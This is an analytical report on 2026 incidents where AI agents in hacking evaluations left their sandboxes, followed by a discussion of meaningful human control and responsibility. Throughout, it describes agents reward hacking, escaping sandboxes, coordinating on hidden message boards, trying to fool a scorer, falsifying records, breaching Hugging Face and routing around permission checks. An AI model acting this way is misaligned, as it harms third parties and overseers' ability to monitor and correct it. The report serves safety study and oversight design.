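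The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers took each piece of output the model had received during the incident and showed it, without context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. So it could recognise the evidence but did not do so while working on the task.

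The researchers then strengthened the signs that the target was real, starting just before the model committed to the malicious package. The share of re-runs containing a remark that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route in every re-run, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of re-runs.

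If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, evidence that it was real should have made the model attack less often. These experiments are limited because the model was continuing from an edited record of its own earlier behaviour. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers that evidence inconclusive on its own.

By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a separate test in late July, a hacking exercise. The model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

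AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledged that an error in the test's prompt sometimes led agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the necessary instructions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported follow-up experiments in which the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. An accidental connection and a false assurance about it are therefore not enough to explain what Mythos 5 did.

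There is less independent evidence on Anthropic's own incidents. In September the company signed an agreement for METR to investigate them, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR does not appear to have published its findings. Three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), separately assessed a section of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so it doesn't confirm or contradict Anthropic's account of the incidents.

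### How newer models did in simulated versions

Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation to find out whether other models would behave the same way. In one, the model had to find a flag reachable only by going outside the stated scope of the exercise. The researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model had an ordinary software task that it could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

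| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary software work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

As Anthropic emphasised, its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise both had higher rates than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns against using these tests for fine rankings, so differences of ten points or so may mean little. Still, the hacking results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and they give little support to the idea that each generation improves on the last, though the sandbox results do show an improvement.

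The hacking exercise is also relevant to a suggestion made in July that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. In the simulated version the scope was stated, but Mythos 5 went beyond it and did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. That rate is probably higher than it would be in a fixed test, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models did severe harm only when they had concluded that at least part of the environment was fake, which in this case was true.

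Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it identified one of its own decisions that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks with a genuine obstacle, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The other was trained without these tasks and did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

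This makes it difficult to treat misalignment as an alternative to carelessness, since Anthropic chose how to train the model as well as how to test it. But a reasonable developer might have made the same training decision with the same information. The difference in the alignment tests was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and there was some weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier.

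### Meta's Muse Spark and the same supplier

A similar case emerged at Meta within a week of Anthropic's disclosure. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed its internal systems. The model had reached the internet because of a sandbox setup error, and Irregular was again the outside partner for the test.

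A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the company's supplier, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Irregular did not treat the event as an escape either, and described it as a basic configuration error rather than a sophisticated cyberattack, according to the trade publication ChannelWise. The misconfiguration explains how Muse Spark got online, but not why it then attacked a company unrelated to the exercise.

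### How responsibility divides between developer and supplier

Irregular built the environments for all four Claude incidents and chose the company name that led Opus 4.7 to the wrong target. Anthropic trained the models, wrote the inaccurate prompts, and ran the software that prevented the January model from giving up. Responsibility for the open connection is harder to assign, because Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between the two companies without explaining who misunderstood what. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still going on (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

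Anthropic and Meta had the same problem with the same supplier, Irregular, which suggests a weakness in its procedures. But either customer could have easily and cheaply checked whether the machines were online before starting a test. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. Each Claude run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to notice the problem.

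Anthropic was also aware that the risks were growing. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) conceded that this effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For these tests, the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

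It now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.

Switching off the hacking filters is easier to defend. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, but would also have blocked the exercises from the start, because the model was told to hack something. A developer that wants to measure a model's full abilities has to turn such filters off, which makes the other precautions more important. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

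Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That puts part of the responsibility on whoever left them open. But much of the damage depended on what the models did once they were online, and Irregular had no part in training them. Anthropic's share of the responsibility grows with the share of the damage that came from misalignment, so the company's revised view of its models in September weakened any case for blaming Irregular. Anthropic had already committed in July to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it did not admit sole fault.

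## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They got online through zero-day flaws, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's models used an open connection on the test machines. The case for calling this a loss of control is therefore stronger than it was for the Claude incidents. It may also be easier to call OpenAI careless, because it had three warnings in the weeks before the attack.

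OpenAI's technical report of August 26 is the fullest account, covering both what the agents did and how the company responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, came out the same day and covers only the agents.

### A sandbox with one shared service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack, which yields a flag as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, intending them to work offline and alone. It let many of them run for days.

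The agents could still reach Artifactory, a storage service for software packages that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. They needed packages for their work, and OpenAI thought an internal service was safer than public ones. But Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could download packages, and many of the sandboxes used the same login to it. According to METR, Artifactory also does not isolate its users from one another, so nothing in the service stopped the agents from noticing each other. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents would stay offline only as long as they found no usable flaw in Artifactory.

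About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, as Anthropic had done in its tests.

### From a missing file to an attack on another company

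The behaviour began in training, with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there. On May 12, an agent that lacked a data file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found these notes and added their own, until they had a working message board. They could do this with the shared login alone, but they had to exploit a flaw to get online, which they first did on May 26.

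A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. Their heavy use of the service brought it down late on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt it, which erased the message board.

Tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest run METR examined, and they set up new message boards later that day. According to OpenAI, these agents came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. Anything the model had learned from using that board would have remained after the rebuild removed it.

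About 1,200 agents joined the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it.

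This became a large joint effort. An agent with an unusually big computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed work on to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task, because the results would help the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. On July 10 an agent found 14 working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. On July 11 agents used these and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extract the company's own credentials, and by the afternoon they were running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. They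 ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone had identified the culprit. The disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the site. The agents did alter one private repository and propose a change to the code, but nobody merged it.

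The explanation for the attack has changed. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR found that most of them already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

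OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. For the same reason, keeping the answers off the internet would probably not have prevented the attack.

### What OpenAI saw and decided

The table sets the agents' actions beside what OpenAI knew at the time.

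| Date in 2026 | What the agents had done | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Built a message board and reached the internet | An internal team observed an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
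| July 5 to 7 | Overloaded Artifactory | An unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise | Rebuilt Artifactory, closed the known route and resumed tests |
| July 16 to 17 | Broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 to 20 | Moved on to OpenAI's own research systems | An alert about unusual account activity, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face of the connection |

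The decision on June 27 to let the run continue is the hardest to defend. The test depended on keeping the agents apart, and the staff who investigated the alert had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a route into the network. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. The staff may have reasoned that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test and that no outsider had been harmed. They apparently did not know that agents had become administrators of Artifactory the day before.

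OpenAI's response on July 5 was much more thorough. Staff took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new sandboxes and restricted the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. These sensible steps might have been enough after an ordinary break-in, but they failed here because OpenAI then launched thousands more agents with the same abilities and access to the same kind of service. OpenAI did not remove Artifactory from the sandboxes entirely until after the attack.

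According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had recognised it again on June 27. This information did not reach the people who decided to resume testing. That could excuse those leaders individually, but it is a weaker excuse for OpenAI, which was responsible for getting such warnings to them.

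OpenAI's two accounts of August 26 differ slightly in how much they concede. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the public summary says they "should have".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on July 13, then disclosed the attack on July 16. The disclosure was the last warning before OpenAI discovered its own involvement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a possible victim, and connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after they first got in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treated this delay as one of the main findings, because the same monitoring failure could allow a more serious attack on a bank or a hospital.

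### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's own training had sometimes encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Agents had also begun to share more serious information through unauthorised channels, although the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same.

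OpenAI thinks the habit of sharing grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. An agent would leave a note as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. In July the agents also adopted each other's goals, so an agent could work on something that had little to do with its own task.

Impossible tasks made this worse. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. The research model rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given some agents far more compute than its customers can buy. The more compute an agent could use, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

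OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its scale was unusual, but the factors behind it were not rare. Impossible tasks, persistent agents and improvised message boards had all appeared together in training by mid-May, in work unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI found the rising trends only when it looked back after the attack, although it had kept the records and could have checked them earlier.

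*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, explains that OpenAI also changed its view of the incident. The company first understood it primarily as a security issue, but now believes that the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic revised its account of the Claude incidents in the same direction that month. Blaming the models does not clear either company of responsibility, because each trained its own.

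### What the missing safeguards might have changed

OpenAI also blames the absence of safeguards that it already used elsewhere. It was monitoring agents' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It also ran the models without the instructions and controls it uses in its products. After the attack, OpenAI estimated what effect each of these safeguards might have had.

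- With the standard instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold.
- A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.
- The monitoring system that OpenAI had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
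- The filters that block dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe.

The last of these would not have been much use, since the filters would have interfered with the test, as in Anthropic's case. OpenAI could have used the others without making the test pointless, though standard instructions to stay within bounds might have lowered the scores it was trying to measure.

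The hundredfold figure comes from preliminary experiments by OpenAI and might not hold for a large group of agents. As a crude estimate, it would reduce the 700 attackers to seven, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for everyone. But a message board with so few willing members might never have led to an attack.

The estimate for monitoring has a different weakness. OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, which it could not have done for a system switched on in June. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI let the run continue after an alert on June 27, and resumed testing two days after another on July 5. An extra day's notice would have prevented the attack only if staff had taken it more seriously than those alerts.

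Despite these reservations, the estimates make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nothing could have been done. A standard of care would take into account that the precautions already existed inside the company and that at least one of them, monitoring, would not have interfered with the test.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The Claude models had often reasoned that the systems they attacked were simulated or within scope. OpenAI's agents seldom reasoned this way. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their actions as unintended. It found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

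Anthropic learned from Mythos 5 that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what it believes. But Mythos 5's reasoning conveniently justified what it went on to do, whereas these agents wrote down reasons not to do what they were doing and then ignored them. It is hard to see why a model would invent such reasons as an excuse.

METR reports that each agent was told to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Those instructions forbid cheating, but they don't necessarily bar an agent from other companies' systems. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt and that the company did not respond when asked about it.

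Some agents refused to take part. One read on the board that others were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed away. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others refused only certain actions. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, but kept using stolen credentials. When another agent asked on the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access.

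Few agents refused. METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Ethical concerns seldom changed what an agent did, and pressure from other agents could override them. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

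No agent tried to warn a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI could have provided an easy way, such as a command that paused the run and alerted a member of staff. Some agents might have used it, and a single report on July 10 would have revealed the plan.

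The two reports disagree about whether agents managed to falsify their records. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the ones it noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to want to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reports may be referring to different logs, but neither makes this clear. Developers can't rely on such records alone to find out what happened if agents can alter them.

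### How the activity stopped

The attack on Hugging Face began to subside before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

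Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems. The alert that led OpenAI to discover what was happening came at 12:03 on July 19, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. They took control of the machine through a flaw that was already public, so OpenAI could have known about at least one of the weaknesses. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and regained administrator access with material that the earlier agents had left behind.

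OpenAI's report does not describe any attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown. Once staff understood what was happening, they could end the runs, although the cleanup took longer. On July 20 they deleted or disabled what the agents had built, including 22 administrator accounts and 311 storage areas used for messages, and blocked all ExploitGym runs. By July 23 they had shut down work using the research model and its close relatives, except for one version they overlooked until July 29. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. Since late May, OpenAI had mostly lacked an understanding of what the agents were doing, rather than the ability to switch them off.

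The company also paused some of its other training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI's longer-term remedies closely match the causes it named. It now requires risky tests to run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls and no route to the internet through another service. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or testing. It is changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which is similar to the training Anthropic regretted leaving out for Mythos 5. It also wants models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

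Perhaps the most important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. New rules will also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the June 27 run if somebody had rated the alert as severe.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

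METR and Redwood had unusually good access to evidence of what the agents did and why. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They believe the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board in the period they studied, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity.

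OpenAI set that period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read came from July 7 or later. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild. Their remit excluded the message boards in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its remedies. OpenAI did add the question of whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

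OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

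Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's misleading description of malicious code was deceptive. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their impressions of the agents' motives, which depend more on the model's judgement.

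None of this outside work tests OpenAI's account of its own decisions. Only the company's own publications describe the late-May sighting, the advice of June 27 and the ignorance of the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for the company's lawyers. A finding of negligence would depend on evidence about the people responsible for the agents, which is therefore much weaker than the evidence about the agents themselves. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings.

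## What control means when no person is involved

OpenAI could have switched off its agents while they were attacking Hugging Face, but nobody at the company knew there was a reason to. Whether such a system is under control depends on what control requires when no person takes part in individual decisions. Many ordinary machines already operate this way without causing alarm.

### Four abilities

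A thermostat turns the heating on and off for months without anyone intervening. An autopilot flies an aircraft for hours while the pilots do other things. Both are normally under control because people keep four abilities.

| Ability | Thermostat | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | The householder chooses a temperature | The pilots choose a course and an altitude |
| Seeing what happens | A display shows the temperature | Instruments show the flight path, and alarms sound when something is wrong |
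| Intervening | The householder turns the heating off | The pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand |
| Bounding what it can reach | The thermostat can switch only the boiler, which has its own safety cut-out | The autopilot can bank the aircraft only so far |

Limiting the harm a system can do can partly make up for not watching it. A family can leave the heating on while they are away because a faulty thermostat will probably do no worse than waste fuel, but pilots have to stay in the cockpit because a faulty autopilot could crash the plane. An AI agent in a working sandbox is more like the thermostat. If the sandbox has a way out to the internet, the agent is more like the autopilot, and a developer that leaves it unwatched is relying on containment it doesn't have.

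Engineers have studied this kind of supervision for decades. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which gives the human supervisor of an automated machine five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Close monitoring can also defeat the purpose of using an AI agent. One example in the paper is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well not have the agent, but if she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she will miss the reply that reveals a colleague's unpublished results.

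They propose that she control the agent mostly before and after it acts. She sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, and later inspects the record and revises the rules. This division of labour is sensible, but the conditions for handing back cover only the kinds of trouble somebody foresaw.

Intervention doesn't always need a person. Anthropic describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was blocked by an automatic permission check. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to get around it, but a second automatic check stopped it. People had control in that case because they had set up the second check in advance.

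### Having control and using it

If a swimmer drowns while a lifeguard is reading a novel, the lifeguard had the ability to see the swimmer and failed to use it, whereas a lifeguard in thick fog would not have had that ability. OpenAI's on-call staff were like the lifeguard who was reading when they advised on June 27 against stopping a run, because they had an alert and the means to act on it.

People tend to use their control less as a system becomes more reliable. Anthropic found Mythos Preview so dependable in early use that staff gave it more freedom and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Staff could still check on the model, but each serious mistake was likely to go further before anyone looked.

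### Meaningful human control

Some critics of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Campaigners and governments have called more broadly for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, without agreeing on what the phrase means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a philosophical account of such control, intended for self-driving cars and other machines as well as weapons.

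They argue that a person's presence is not enough for control. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop", but has too little information and too few options to control anything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about people who are expected to supervise systems that act far faster than any human can follow. Someone who made the important choices earlier and from far away can still be in control if two conditions hold.

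The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. A system likewise tracks a reason only if it would have acted differently had the reason been different, so it can produce good results without tracking the right reasons. They give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled its pictures correctly only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

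Later work, which Baum and colleagues build on, distinguishes immediate reasons from the plans and values behind them. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. AI agents often fail this way. When a researcher asked an early Mythos version to end one evaluation job, it shut down all the similar jobs that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In October 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent admitted that agents it was testing had tried over 2,600 times in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that they were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. The agents were pursuing the aim they had, but a sensible person would not have thought it justified so many attempts to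 get past another company's defences.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. That person's responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for it because they decided to drink. A pilot who finds that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system prevents a necessary manoeuvre may be responsible for not having checked the system before take-off, unless the designers made such a check impossible.

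Both kinds of understanding must belong to the same person. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when the leaders who approved restarting testing did not know about the message board that other staff had seen.

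Control in this sense doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and a thief who runs a stolen model and understands it well might too.

Both conditions are very general, which makes them hard to apply in practice. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that nobody had yet worked out which properties of a system would satisfy them across different uses. The account is also hard to use for separating loss of control from negligence, because the tracing condition makes responsibility part of the definition of control. If a company runs an agent that nobody there properly understands, the agent is outside meaningful human control from the start, even if it never does anything wrong. Failing to put someone in charge who understands it would often be careless too, so the same fact would support both descriptions.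 The account is a good guide to what a developer should arrange beforehand, but the four abilities are more useful for describing an incident, because people can have or lack them whoever is at fault.

### The responsibility gap

If responsibility requires control, a machine that nobody controls might do harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines have this effect. In his view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and takes responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

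A learning machine changes its own rules while it is running. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its program since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot pet that has learned to gallop to save its battery injures a child. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so errors like these are not simply defects. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close.

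One reply is to look for an earlier decision. Nobody could have predicted that the lift would strand this executive on this morning, but somebody chose to install a lift that experiments while carrying passengers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to ensure that there is always such a person. Anticipating part of this reply, Matthias accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but he considered that a separate matter and added that there might have been no safer design to choose. That last point is reasonable for a lift, but less so for an AI agent in a test, because the developer can usually choose a better sandbox or closer monitoring even if no more predictable model is available.

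Baum and colleagues separate responsibility from blame. They argue that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. Answering for it means explaining to the people affected why it was done. This closes part of the gap, since somebody always owes an explanation, but it still leaves nobody to blame when nobody was careless.

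Perhaps there doesn't have to be a culprit. Matthias himself gives the case of a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because poor visibility and a 20-minute signal delay make it impossible to steer well. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Such cases are tolerable while they are rare, but they would be much harder to accept if companies could create them at will by building systems they don't understand.

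Foreseeability also changes over time. The first developer whose agent does something unheard of can fairly claim that nobody expected it, but later developers can't once the incident is public. As companies publish more incidents, fewer new ones can fairly be called unforeseeable.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The opposite error is to blame someone who had too little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company that built it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes how operators get into this position. The system decides so quickly and handles so much information that they lose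 track of their role, and they can no longer steer it effectively, although they are still formally in the loop or legally liable.

An employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions in an hour is an obvious candidate. The company can say that a human approved every step, but the employee had no time to understand any of them. An engineer on call during a test may be another, depending on what the company had told the engineer and whether someone junior could really stop an expensive run. An investigator can ask which of the four abilities the person had at the time. If the person had only a button and a few seconds to decide, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

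### The Mythos email

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview had got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. The model had been instructed to escape, but two press reports left this out and made it sound as if the model had acted on its own initiative. Booth wrote that Anthropic had realised the model "had gained unauthorized access" after one of its researchers, who was in a park, received an email from it. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, identified the recipient as Sam Bowman, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, and reported that the model told him it was on the internet despite having started out isolated from it.

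According to the system card Anthropic published for the model, the incident took place during a behavioural test in which a simulated user, not a live person, gave the instructions. The simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The computer was supposed to reach only a small number of approved services, but the model found a way to get general internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic thought the model was trying to demonstrate its success.

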